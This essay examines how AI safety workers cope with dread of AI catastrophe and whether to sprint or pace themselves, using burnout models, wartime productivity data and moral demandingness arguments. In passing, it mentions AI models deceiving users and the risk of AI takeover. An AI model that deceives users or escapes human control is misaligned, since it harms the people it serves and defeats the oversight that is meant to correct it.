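On April Fools' Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a post announcing "Death with Dignity" as the institute's new strategy. Although the title was a joke, Yudkowsky seriously thought that humanity would almost certainly fail to control advanced AI, and he advised people to aim at failing with more dignity. In a passage quoted by Scammell and DivineMango, he called this "something you can actually obtain, even in this situation".

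The advice addresses a problem of motivation. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* points out that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, instead of whatever has the best chance. They may lie in bed depressed or spend a technology salary on short-term pleasures. Yudkowsky's solution was to measure progress by the odds of survival, where odds are p / (1 − p) for a probability p:

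dignity gained = log₂(odds after / odds before)

On a scale that scores each doubling of the odds of survival as one unit, raising humanity's chance from 0.1% to 0.2% scores the same as raising it from 50% to 67%. A researcher who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless can therefore still see that her work matters. But the second improvement adds about 17 percentage points and the first adds only 0.1, so the scale is a poor measure of how much good each would do.

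Much of the argument is about where humanity stands on this scale. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky argues that events could still go many different ways, and that extra effort is most valuable when this is so. Someone who agrees with him doesn't need Yudkowsky's reframing, because ordinary hope is reason enough to work.

Others accepted the odds for the sake of argument but disliked the attitude. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish called the phrase "demotivating and depressing" because it made him think of a terminally ill patient who has peacefully stopped fighting. He preferred an image from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if one of them will turn up. Both men wanted people to do whatever most improved the odds, and disagreed only about which words would motivate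 them to do it. Ladish acknowledged that others might react differently, and nobody has tested which phrase keeps people working longer.

Pessimism didn't stop MIRI from acting. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. This doesn't show that the slogan was harmless, because some of MIRI's readers could still have lost heart.

Yudkowsky says in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025) that he copes because he dislikes drama, remembers that the end of the world is not about him, and has simply decided to stay sane. He doubts that this will work for many others, and says medication may be the better answer when the problem is brain chemistry. One reader objected that losing self-control isn't the main danger, because people whose sense of purpose depends on the world outlasting them may stay calm and still have no idea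 what to do with their lives.

### Lewis, acceptance and futures worth working for

At a winter gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area in December 2022, Clara Collier read aloud from C. S. Lewis's essay "On Living in an Atomic Age". Lewis tells readers to live as their ancestors did during plague and Viking raids. He argues that death was already certain before the atomic bomb existed, and that if the bomb comes, people should be working, listening to music, bathing the children or chatting over a pint when it does.

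C. S. Lewis's advice not to let fear of the atomic bomb take over daily life is persuasive about free time, because panic wouldn't have stopped a bomb and would have spoiled the time people had. His argument that death was already certain is weaker against extinction, because people who accept their own deaths usually expect children, friends and strangers to live on after them. Most of his readers also had no influence over nuclear weapons, whereas AI safety researchers are paid to reduce the danger they fear. They can follow his advice outside work, but their jobs still require them to think about that danger.

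Barak makes a similar argument using probabilities. If there is a chance X of a disaster that a person can't affect, she should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X, as most people did during the Cold War. A reader replied that people do think about unlikely dangers, since they wear seatbelts and avoid smoking. Barak agreed that people should take sensible precautions and then put the matter out of their minds. He gives the same advice to those who, like him, work on reducing X, because constant worry would make them worse at it. Millions of people were able to live normally under the threat of the Cold War, but this doesn't show that the threat was small, since only survivors can look back on it.

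Greenberg recommends combining acceptance with action. Rodriguez summarises his idea of acceptance as ceasing to rebel mentally against reality so that one can act, which is different from resignation. Greenberg's example is a patient who accepts that she will probably die and does everything she can to improve her chances. Ladish used a dying patient to illustrate giving up, so the important difference is whether the person still takes the next useful step.

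There is some evidence that taking action helps. Greenberg compared it with behavioural activation, a well-supported treatment for depression. Patients schedule activities they used to enjoy, even if they expect to get nothing from them, and usually enjoy them more than they predicted. This fits the relief that some of his survey respondents felt once they started work. But researchers have not shown that behavioural activation works for dread about AI.

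Rodriguez divides the possible futures into those in which humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, those in which AI was never a serious danger, and those in which effort can change the result. She lets herself feel sad about the doomed futures and works for the ones she can affect. If, for example, she gave the three kinds probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, she would expect her work to matter in only 30% of cases, but those are the only cases that could give her a reason to choose one project over another.

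In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky warned against similar reasoning, in which people meet a discouraging fact, decide that they are doomed if it is true, carry on as if it were false, and then do the same with the next one. Someone who makes three independent assumptions of this kind, each with a 30% chance of being right, is planning for a world that has less than a 3% chance of existing. Rodriguez's method avoids this mistake as long as she keeps all three probabilities in mind and uses the division only to choose what to work on. It fails if she starts to believe that the hopeful futures are the likely ones, or neglects a plan that would work in more futures.

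### When weighing the evidence doesn't help

In cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for anxiety, therapists often ask clients to weigh the evidence for a frightening thought. For example, a man whose friend hasn't answered a message may think the friend no longer likes him. Listing the evidence on each side makes him feel better because it shows that his fear was exaggerated and the friend is probably busy.

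Greenberg thinks that questioning whether a fear is realistic often fails with people who work on existential risk, because they have already examined the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. The therapist may know much less about the subject than the client does. If she keeps asking whether things are really so bad, the client may decide, as Bella did, that she isn't listening. And if the client does feel better, it may be because the therapist has talked him out of a reasonable estimate of the danger.

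Therapists can help clients cope with a forecast of catastrophe without disputing it. *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges*, an 80,000 Hours interview with a therapist, discusses exposure therapy and anxiety about the end of the world. In exposure therapy, clients deliberately face what they fear without their usual ways of escaping it. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe might think about the possibility for a set time without opening a news site or asking a colleague for reassurance. The client is meant to learn that the thought is bearable, which may be true even if the danger is real.

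Weighing the evidence can still help. Some people have read only the most alarming forecasts and would benefit from hearing the other side. Others have a reasonable view of AI but an unrealistic belief about themselves, such as that taking a weekend off could ruin humanity's future. A therapist can examine that belief without knowing anything about neural networks.

### How afraid should anyone be?

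Rodriguez asked Greenberg how much anxiety would be proportionate to problems this large. It can seem that no amount would be too much, since someone who is frightened before a job interview should be far more frightened of human extinction.

This answer combines two separate issues, whether an emotion fits the facts and whether it helps. Fear fits when the danger is real, and grief fits when the loss is real. An emotion helps when it leads to better decisions or a better life. Fear of a nearby bear fits the facts, but if running would make the bear give chase, the person may be better off calm.

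Greenberg separates the two with a thought experiment from David Burns, who helped to popularise cognitive behavioural therapy. People imagine a dial that controls how much fear they feel, then decide whether to leave it where it is, turn it down or set it to zero. Burns found that patients sometimes resisted treatment because they thought the therapist wanted to remove the emotion completely, which seemed wrong to them. The dial lets them choose their own level. Rodriguez had just said that strong fear felt like the correct response and that she relied on fear and guilt to make herself work. When she considered the dial, she saw at once that she would turn it down a long way, but not to zero.

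Her answer doesn't imply that extinction is less likely or less terrible than she thought. A person's emotions can fit the facts without the person feeling fear all day. Greenberg observed that people who lose someone they love don't feel equally sad every hour. A few days later they may eat breakfast without thinking of the death and be overcome by it in the afternoon, but nobody would say that at breakfast they had forgotten how bad it was. Fear can't be strictly proportional to the stakes anyway, because nobody can feel eight billion times as much fear for humanity as for one person.

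There is a serious argument for staying more afraid. Fear draws attention to danger, and someone who becomes comfortable may stop looking for warning signs or drift into easier work. People also can't set their level of fear at will, and those who try to calm themselves may do it by persuading themselves that the risk is small. Hutchinson offers a way to guard against this. She wants to keep studying how the future might go and how likely each outcome is, but she thinks her duty is to improve the world, not to feel its sadness. She compares this to measuring the sun's brightness with instruments instead of staring at it. A researcher can do the same by writing down her probability estimate before she works on her fear, then checking afterwards that any change in the estimate came from evidence.

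### Could fear be shaping the forecasts?

All of these responses assume that the danger is real. Some critics think the forecasts are wrong, and a few experts have recently become much less worried. In January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job the month before because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. If these people are right, many others have suffered a good deal of dread over a danger much smaller than they believed.

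Valentine accepts that AI poses a real problem but suggests that distress partly produces the forecasts of catastrophe. His parents had heard many predictions of the end of the world, including one that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and his father thought that people were projecting their fear of death onto the world. Valentine similarly suggests that some people carry pain from very early childhood, express it by describing the world as horrifying, and confirm one another's horror when they gather. He compares the result to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever, because catastrophe seems closer each year but does not come. He proposed that the community reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 still felt basically as it had in mid-2025.

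*Here, have a calmness video* notes that frightened people are more likely than calm ones to post about their feelings. Readers then see mostly fear, become frightened and post about it themselves. This could happen whether the danger was large or small, so the mood of a forum is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

The childhood theory is harder to assess because, as Valentine admits, people who don't fit it would struggle to prove that they don't. The theory also can't show whether the forecasts are correct, since a person can reach a true belief for bad reasons. Optimists have motives too. A reader of Barak's post suspected that AI companies attract and keep unusually hopeful people, whether or not the evidence justifies their hope.

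A reader quickly objected to Valentine's choice of date, replying that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. They would therefore learn little from an uneventful 2028. The summit leaders' median of 2033 supports the reader's point. Valentine answered that most of what he heard was about the next few years. That may be because such forecasts attract more attention, rather than because most forecasters believe them.

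Events in 2026 have weakened one part of Valentine's case. AI has become much more capable since he wrote, and it is already hard to argue that the situation feels basically as it did in mid-2025. People who predicted rapid progress were responding to something real. But the progress since then supports their forecasts of speed more than their forecasts of disaster, since fast progress could end well or terribly.

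The changes of mind that Transformer reports are also hard to explain as a Shepard tone, in which alarm only ever rises. Dalrymple's estimate fell by a factor of about seven when he judged the evidence had improved. Other researchers looked at the same progress and stayed worried. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected many methods to break down once models reached that level. This looks like an ordinary disagreement over whether methods that work on today's systems will work on stronger ones.

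Individuals can still test Valentine's suspicion on themselves. Ruth could write down predictions about AI for the next six months, such as how often models will deceive their users and how well safety methods will work, and give each a probability. If fear isn't distorting her judgement, things she gives a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. If the bad outcomes she gives a 30% chance happen only 10% of the time over several rounds, she should lower her estimates for other bad outcomes too, including catastrophe.

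## Should people sprint or pace themselves?

People's timelines affect how hard they think they should work. A researcher who expects the decisive period to end in two years may decide that she can rest afterwards, but she needs a pace she can sustain if she expects it to last twenty. Most people who argue about this in public accept that humans need rest, but they disagree about how long their work will matter and how much the extra hours produce.

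### Borrowing from the future

In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon observes that people can nearly always get more done for a while by using up something they will need later. They can skip sleep and exercise, run up credit card debt, or call in favours from friends. She compares this to borrowing from the future, and thinks two things determine how much borrowing makes sense.

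Whether to sprint depends partly on how long the emergency lasts. Skipping a night's sleep may help someone who has to finish in the next five hours, but someone who wants to get as much as possible done in a year should go to bed. Other resources run down more slowly, so a person could stop seeing friends for a month without much harm, but not for five years.

The other is how well she knows what to do. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly what would help, so a mind-numbing job with very long hours may be worth it even if it leaves her duller. Someone without such a clear plan doesn't know which of her abilities she will need, so she should be slower to give up her health, curiosity or wide reading. Any of these may turn out to matter more than what she got in exchange.

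Salamon was very unsure about timelines when she wrote this in 2022, and wouldn't have been surprised if the greatest danger came within a couple of years or after more than thirty. Her conclusion depended more on the fact that nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe. Given that, she thought most people who were burning themselves out on one approach might contribute at least as much by building general abilities, even over five years. She had seen people exhaust themselves in fairly arbitrary machine learning internships because they felt that AI risk required it.

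Salamon had also noticed that some people lost serious hobbies or intellectual interests after they began to worry about AI, which a count of hours would not show. When asked for numbers, she could easily name five people who had told her this unprompted, and she suspected the same of about 20 more. Many still set aside free days but could no longer enjoy an afternoon on the beach with friends. She knows a great many people in the field, so her list is weak evidence of how common this is.

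One reader objected that plenty of people need the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and wrongly assume they couldn't cope with anything harder. Salamon agreed that many people underestimate what they can do, and thought they were often the same people who burn out. She suggested looking at how the emergency changes someone's habits. Someone who starts exercising, studies a new subject and finally has an awkward conversation is becoming more capable, while someone who lives on stimulants in a filthy house and has no time to read a textbook is using up energy they will need later.

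### Shlegeris's case for accepting burnout

Salamon had written that she saw more burnout than was best for reducing AI risk. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research asked how much burnout would be best. He suggested it might be a lot, but stressed that he was very unsure.

Shlegeris argued that some people are good enough for a safety organisation to employ if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. At 35 hours, they wouldn't be hired and so would contribute nothing to the organisation. If they try 60, they may keep it up, or they may burn out and leave the field for good. He thought that trying could still have the higher expected value, especially if work done soon is worth much more than work done later. That might be so if many more people want to work on alignment in future, because each one would then matter less.

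Salamon thought this reasoning would hold if one engineering project decided whether AI was safe and each person's contribution ended within a year or two, but she didn't think that was our situation. The field was growing, but not extremely fast, and a newcomer who stays alert and keeps learning can expect to be more productive in two years, which roughly makes up for having more colleagues. In 2009 Salamon had told herself that she needed to work hard for only five years, or perhaps ten, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort, but thirteen years later she still didn't think she was negligible.

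She also argued that people below the hiring line can still contribute, because no single project accounts for most of what matters and they can do something useful elsewhere. Someone just above the line adds less than it seems, because the organisation would otherwise have hired the next candidate. If the person hired produces 1.3 units a year and the runner-up would have produced 1.2, the hire adds 0.1. The new hire also uses some of the managers' limited time.

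Finally, Salamon argued that researchers need to notice when a project has stopped making sense and be willing to back out of it, even if they lose face. She expected people who average 35 hours a week to do this more than people who average 60, though she had nothing against brief sprints. Shlegeris agreed with "a bunch of this" but didn't specify which parts.

Another reader thought it unwise to test whether one burns out at 60 hours a week. He recommended trying several jobs and teams to find one where long hours come easily, and getting more done per hour. This seems reasonable, since people differ a great deal and some have worked 50 to 70 hours a week for years because they enjoy it. But an applicant can rarely try four teams before accepting a job, and enjoying a schedule for the first three months doesn't prove that the enjoyment will last.

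### A model of the choice

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a sprinter produces 1.3 units of work a year and burns out at a rate of 0.35 a year, while a steady worker produces 1.0 unit a year and burns out at a rate of 0.10. Both leave for good when they burn out. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured burnout rates at different working hours in AI safety.

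The chance that a person is still working after t years is e^(−hazard × t). After two years that is 50% for the sprinter and 82% for the steady worker. Adding up what each can expect to produce over T years gives

expected output = rate × (1 − e^(−hazard × T)) / hazard

| Years | Sprinter | Steady worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.59 |
| 5 | 3.07 | 3.93 |
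| 10 | 3.60 | 6.32 |

The sprinter is ahead of the steady worker for the first 2.3 years and behind after that. Over six months she produces 22% more. At two years her lead is only 3%, and she has accepted a 50% chance of burning out instead of 18%. The model therefore supports a sprint of a few months much more strongly than one of two years.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the crossing point:

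| Assumption | How long the sprinter stays ahead |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2.3 years |
| Sprinter produces 1.1 units a year | 0.8 years |
| Sprinter produces 1.71 units a year (60 hours against 35, with output proportional to hours) | 5.4 years |
| Sprinter's hazard is 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Sprinter's hazard is 0.20 | 6.2 years |
| Work loses 22% of its value each year | 2.6 years |
| Work loses more than 52% of its value each year | Always |

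Shlegeris's discount on later work has surprisingly little effect unless it is enormous. It matters much more whether the extra hours produce anything and how much they raise the risk of burnout.

The assumption that burnout is permanent also matters. If people come back after a break, then over the long run

average output = rate / (1 + hazard × years away)

If each recovery takes a year, the sprinter averages 0.96 units a year and the steady worker 0.91. The sprinter stays ahead as long as recovery takes less than about 16 months. This is a better argument for sprinting than the discount, but it assumes that people come back as productive as before and no more likely to burn out again. It also counts only the work lost to burnout and leaves out the misery.

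Shlegeris and Salamon had their exchange more than four years ago. By the original numbers, about 21% of people who started sprinting then would still be working now, compared with 64% of those who kept a steady pace. Anyone who exhausted themselves in 2022 because they thought later work would hardly matter has missed a period of very rapid AI progress.

### What long hours produce

The best-known evidence on how output changes with working hours comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. The government had suspended its limits on working time, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours were common. Investigators recorded hours and output, mostly in 1916. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) analysed 122 weekly observations on four groups: 100 women and 56 men who shaped the bodies of fuzes, 40 women who cut screw threads, and 15 youths who bored caps.

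Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above 49, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. People who worked 70 hours produced about as much as people who worked 56. With total hours held constant, people produced about 10% less in weeks when they worked Sunday and had no rest day, so six eight-hour days yielded slightly more than seven ten-hour days.

We can use this curve to check the sprint model. A munitions worker's output peaked at 63 hours, at 1.3 times what she would have produced at 43. On the same curve, a researcher who already works 48 hours could raise her output by at most about 17% by working longer. Going from 35 hours to 60, as in Shlegeris's comparison, would raise output by nearly 60%. But about two thirds of that gain would come by the 49th hour, so his candidate could get most of the benefit from an ordinary full-time job.

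Pencavel acknowledges the study's limits. It has few observations, and workers whom long hours had made ill were absent from the factory, so the figures may understate the damage. In a separate sample of 43 women who cut heavy shell forgings, output kept rising roughly in proportion to hours, although some worked as many as 63 hours a week. Pencavel concludes that the point at which extra hours stop being worthwhile varies with the worker and the job.

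In a modern study of call-centre agents over 33,123 working days, Collewet and Sauermann (2017) found no such point. According to Soon's summary in *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, when the same agent worked 1% longer in a day, she handled about 0.9% more calls. Neither study assigned hours at random, so employers may have given longer shifts when there was more to do. The call-centre result also compares one day with another, and a person may work well through one long day but not through six months of them. A follow-up to the munitions study, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016), found that workers who had too little time to recover from a long week did worse afterwards. A researcher who judges her pace by this week's output could easily miss that later decline.

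Long hours also affect health. In 2021 the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated that people who work 55 hours or more a week have a 35% higher risk of stroke than people who work 35 to 40, and a 17% higher risk of dying from ischaemic heart disease. If a young researcher's chance of a stroke over the next two years is 1 in 5,000, a 35% increase adds about 1 in 14,000. That is a poor reason to refuse a short sprint, though a much better one not to work that way for thirty years. Long hours lead to mistakes sooner than to illness. Pencavel cites research linking weeks of 60 hours or more to a 23% higher rate of injury, and shifts of more than 12 hours to more errors by hospital nurses. An AI evaluator at the end of a 14-hour day may similarly misread a test result.

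### Hours at AI companies

People at the largest AI companies report working far beyond any of these thresholds. *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025) describes top researchers and executives who regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week, several of whom compared their situation to war. Smaller companies have copied the habit. *Overwork is so back* (Axios, 2025) describes a start-up job advert that required attendance seven days a week and offered free housing and a subscription to a dating service. It also reports a rise in Saturday takeaway orders on company cards in San Francisco.

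The BBC reported similar hours in August 2026. According to TechSpot, some OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the BBC that major pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. One former OpenAI technical employee worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025, and now works 50 to 60 at another start-up, except during intense periods before a release.

Ninety hours a week is almost 13 hours a day, seven days a week, which leaves 11 hours a day for sleep, meals, travel and time with other people. No group in Pencavel's main data averaged more than 72.5 hours in any week, so his curve doesn't extend to 90, though it was already falling well before 72.5. We also can't tell from the reports what hours are typical, because reporters looked for people who work long hours, and an interviewee may count an evening of reading colleagues' messages as work. The published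 figures don't separate safety staff from other staff either.

A company's safety team may have to work long hours because other teams do. If engineers finish a new version of a model on Saturday night, a safety researcher has to start testing it on Sunday or delay the release, even if she had decided to work at a steady pace.

### Is research like making shells?

Research output is harder to count than a munitions worker's, and some of it depends only loosely on hours worked. A reader who replied to Salamon argued that alignment research needs insights more than labour, and that people who produce many insights usually arrange their schedules around mental comfort. His example was June Huh, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician known for short working days. One mathematician's experience is weak evidence of what would suit other people, and we don't know how much Huh would have discovered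 if he had worked longer days.

The value of extra hours probably depends on the task. Someone who labels data or fixes a broken experiment may get almost as much done in the ninth hour as in the eighth. In experiments with AI models, being awake at midnight to restart a failed run can save a whole day. Someone who is choosing what to study next may get nothing from the ninth hour, or may choose badly, which wastes the hours that follow. Suppose a rested researcher works 45 hours a week and spends 80% of them on projects worth doing, while a tired one works 60 hours and spends 55% of them on such projects. The rested researcher does 36 useful hours a week and the tired one does 33.

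Shlegeris and Salamon may have disagreed partly because they were thinking of different work. Salamon used Redwood's machine learning experiments as her example of a project where working 60 hours would produce more than working 35. She thought much of the rest of the field was still trying to work out what to do.

Distance runners offer a useful comparison. They don't train as hard as they can every day, because their bodies adapt to a hard session during the rest that follows. If they skip the rest, they get slower. Before an important race, they train less for a week or more so that they arrive fresh, and nobody takes this as a sign that they don't care about winning.

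A runner knows the date of her race, and if she trains too much, her times get worse and her coach notices. A tired AI safety researcher may spend three months on a bad idea and feel that she has never worked harder. One person who replied to Salamon described how staying up late to work used to feel virtuous, even when it obviously spoiled the next day. Researchers also don't know when their effort will matter most, or whether that period has already started.

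### How much weight should short timelines get?

Some people accept that a long sprint would be a mistake if AI takes ten years, but say they should still plan for short timelines because their work would matter most if AI arrives early, when fewer people are prepared and the risk of losing control is higher. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines this claim. It defines "leverage" as the difference a person can make if a given timeline turns out to be right, regardless of how likely that timeline is.

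The note compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Longer timelines give the field more time to train people, raise money and understand the problem. Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, mainly because a rapid transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

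Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well pass this test, so they should concentrate on shorter timelines. Funders should look further ahead, because money takes time to spend well. People who work on other problems, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, probably have the most leverage if AI takes more than ten years. Forethought published these rough estimates in a note to get feedback, and they depend on debatable judgements about politics in China and the United States. Even so, they give a new graduate little reason to act as though only the next two years count.

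Combining leverage with the sprint model shows how confident a researcher would have to be that time is short for sprinting to be worthwhile. Suppose useful work will end after either two years or ten, and she doesn't know which. She plans to sprint for two years, then slow down if the work continues. In the ten-year case, she can expect to produce 4.6 units, because she has only a 50% chance of getting through the sprint, while a steady worker produces 6.3. Sprinting therefore loses her 1.7 units in the ten-year case and gains her 0.06 in the two-year case. To break even, she would have to be 97% sure of the two-year case, or 86% sure if work there counted five times as much.

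Those figures assume that the sprinter produces only 30% more. If her output rose in proportion to her hours, from 35 to 60, she would need to be only 63% sure, or 26% sure with the fivefold leverage. Many people in the field have timelines short enough for that. A person deciding whether to sprint therefore needs a rough idea of how much her extra hours would produce, as well as a view on AI.

Campaigners also face this choice. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, argues that they should prepare for a long war. Her own plan runs for another three to six years and is meant to do some good along the way. Protests start small and need many people to cooperate for years. Some new volunteers find this frustrating and would rather try for a viral video, which one person can make in days but which will probably achieve little. They tell her she isn't taking the danger seriously, and she thinks they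 are mistaking panic for seriousness. She suspects many of them get through each day by telling themselves they need to last only three years, after which they will have won or be dead. Some become so burnt out that death begins to seem like a relief.

This leaves a gap if AI arrives within three years, since a movement that is still growing may be too small to matter by then. But a volunteer can't close that gap by working late on something that still wouldn't succeed in time. Short timelines favour a sprint only when more hours would finish a particular task in time, which is also Salamon's point about the mortgage.

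People may also be able to work as if timelines are short without living that way. Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, describes a "Fast World", in which AI will transform everything within a few years, and a "Slow World", in which there is always next year. She thinks people who work on AI risk should do that work in the Fast World and spend the rest of their time in the Slow World. When a friend gets engaged, she wants to look forward with them to decades of marriage, without silently subtracting the years after 2027. She admits that this is a kind of denial, but it has practical advantages, because people who feel that time is running out make impulsive decisions and pass up anything that takes a long time to bring benefits.

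### If AI does most of the research

So far, AI hasn't shortened the working week at the companies that build it. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google report heavier workloads and extra reviewing, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI, Meta and Google workers say AI jobs mean 90-hour weeks*, although AI companies had promised the opposite. Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* says an engineering director at Google once predicted a four-day week by 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*, reports that Berkeley researchers found AI led employees at a 200-person technology company to take on more tasks, which put them at risk of burnout.

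People may have reason to sprint now if AI will soon do most safety research. A person's own experiments may be worth little once an AI can run a thousand better ones overnight. Work done before then may be worth more than it looks, since it can shape the AIs that do the later research and the methods people use to check it. This is a stronger form of Shlegeris's discount, and in the model it means that human work stops counting at some date. The sprinter produces 15% more than the steady worker if that date is a year away, but 7% less if it is three years away.

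The opposite conclusion follows if people remain in charge for a while after AI starts doing most of the work. They would have to decide what thousands of AIs should research, whether to trust the results and when to stop them, so an hour of good human judgement could be worth far more than it is today. Suppose that two ordinary years are followed by a decisive six months in which work is worth ten times as much and everybody sprints. Someone who has already sprinted for two years has an expected total of 4.8 units, while someone who has worked steadily has 6.7, because she is much more likely to still be working in those six months.

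In 2021 Eli Tyre wrote about how to prepare for "final crunch time". He started from the claim that most useful alignment work would happen in the last few years or months, when researchers could experiment on powerful systems. If so, he argued, people should spend the years before that studying the subjects they will need, fixing their sleep, curing their procrastination and practising picking up new AI tools quickly. He suggested setting aside a week or a month each year to optimise for research output regardless of cost, so that people would find out in advance what helps them.

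Tyre also wanted people to experiment to find how much rest makes them most productive. He warned against taking only the minimum they need to keep functioning, which may be much less than the most productive amount. As an example, he recalled that Yudkowsky had once wondered whether to take two days off between research days, because his work seemed better when he happened to do so.

Forethought's scenarios suggest that the length of such a crunch depends on when AI automates its own research. If this happens by the end of 2027, progress afterwards will probably be very fast, leaving little time to put controlled AI researchers to work on safety. If it happens later, progress will likely be slower, and people will have longer to direct these AI researchers. Saving energy for the crunch therefore makes most sense for people who expect slower progress. Those who expect fast progress have more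 reason to use their energy now, provided they have something definite to work on.

Nobody will announce when the decisive months begin, and a reader of Tyre's post worried that people would waste much of that time arguing about whether to declare a crunch. Another danger is that a company with a release every two months could ask for a final effort six times a year, since the BBC's interviews suggest that every model release can feel like the decisive one.

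A team can guard against both by agreeing on the terms beforehand. Ruth and her colleagues might decide to sprint if a new model passes a particular test of dangerous ability. The sprint would last no more than six weeks, with one full day off in every seven and two weeks' leave at the end. Before extending it, they should consult someone who has been sleeping normally.

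## How much can a cause demand of a person?

Ruth and her colleagues can agree on a sensible pace and still feel guilty every time they stop working. Many people in AI safety hold moral beliefs that seem to make rest indefensible, and advice about sleep and productivity only partly answers them. Philosophers use the term "demandingness" for how much sacrifice a moral view requires of the person who holds it.

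### The argument against taking the evening off

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries who didn't help them were doing wrong, not just missing a chance to be generous. In his example, someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes. Singer thought that neither distance nor the presence of other people who could help but didn't changed this duty. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* credits the essay with inspiring the modern effective giving movement.

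Singer wrote mostly about money but drew the same conclusion about time. He argued that while disasters like this continue, "we ought, morally, to be working full time to relieve great suffering".

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, extended this kind of reasoning to the distant future. He wrote for utilitarians, who think we should bring about as much wellbeing as possible. If humanity survives, it might settle other star systems and last for billions of years. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so a utilitarian should accept a 10-million-year delay in settling them to make survival one percentage point more likely. Bostrom summed up the utilitarian's duty in the slogan "Minimize existential risk!"

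Put together and applied to an AI safety researcher, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suffering and death are very bad.
2. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. It doesn't matter how far away the victims are or how many other people could help.
4. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing.
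5. AI safety work makes extinction less likely, and another hour of it makes extinction less likely still.
6. An hour of rest is not comparable in importance to the lives that an hour of work can be expected to save.

The researcher therefore ought to work another hour, and then another, until more work would do no more good.

A short calculation makes the sixth premise vivid. Forty hours a week for 50 weeks a year over 40 years comes to 80,000 hours. If a career of that length cuts the risk of eight billion deaths by one in a million, then

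expected lives saved per hour = (8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000) / 80,000 = 0.1

The career saves 8,000 expected lives, or one for every ten hours. By this reckoning, watching a three-hour film means 0.3 fewer lives saved, and taking a two-week holiday means eight fewer.

Some people in the field would consider one in a million a low estimate of how much one career can reduce the risk of extinction, though it may sound high. Suppose the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers reduce the risk by one percentage point over ten years. That saves 80 million expected lives in 22 million hours of work, or 3.6 lives an hour. Counting future people makes the figure absurdly large. On Bostrom's more cautious assumptions, our supercluster of galaxies could support about 10²³ people at once, so a career that reduces the risk by one in a million would save more than a trillion expected lives per hour.

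Bostrom acknowledged that the case is weaker for people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction would be bad mainly because each living person would lose, on average, 40 years of life. He put this loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, very important but not more important than everything else. He added that the stakes could become enormous again if people alive today had even a 1% chance of living to enjoy that future.

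### What is the next hour worth?

The figure of 0.1 lives is an average over a whole career, but Ruth is deciding about one more hour at the end of a long week. If her output followed the curve for munitions workers, her 56th hour would be worth half as much as an ordinary one and her 63rd would be worth nothing. The average may also be too high. If the runner-up for her job would have done 90% as well, her career saves only 800 expected lives, not 8,000.

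Ruth's work might also achieve nothing, or do harm. For example, a method that makes models more obedient could make them easier to sell and so speed up their development. Suppose her research has a 40% chance of cutting the risk by five in a million, a 40% chance of changing nothing and a 20% chance of raising the risk by five in a million. The expected effect is still a reduction of one in a million, so a committed utilitarian can accept this doubt and keep working. But if she chose her projects more carefully and moved five percentage points from the harmful outcome to the helpful one, the expected reduction would rise to 1.5 in a million. At her original rate, the same gain would take another 40,000 hours of work.

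Tiredness affects later work as well as tonight's. If Ruth has 60,000 working hours left, three extra hours tonight are a net loss if they raise her chance of leaving the field for good by more than 1 in 20,000. Nobody can estimate the effect of one evening that precisely. The comparison comes out the same whether an hour of work saves a tenth of a life or a trillion lives, because that value multiplies both the hours she gains and the hours she might lose. The size of the stakes therefore doesn't help Ruth decide whether to work tonight or sleep so that she can work next year.

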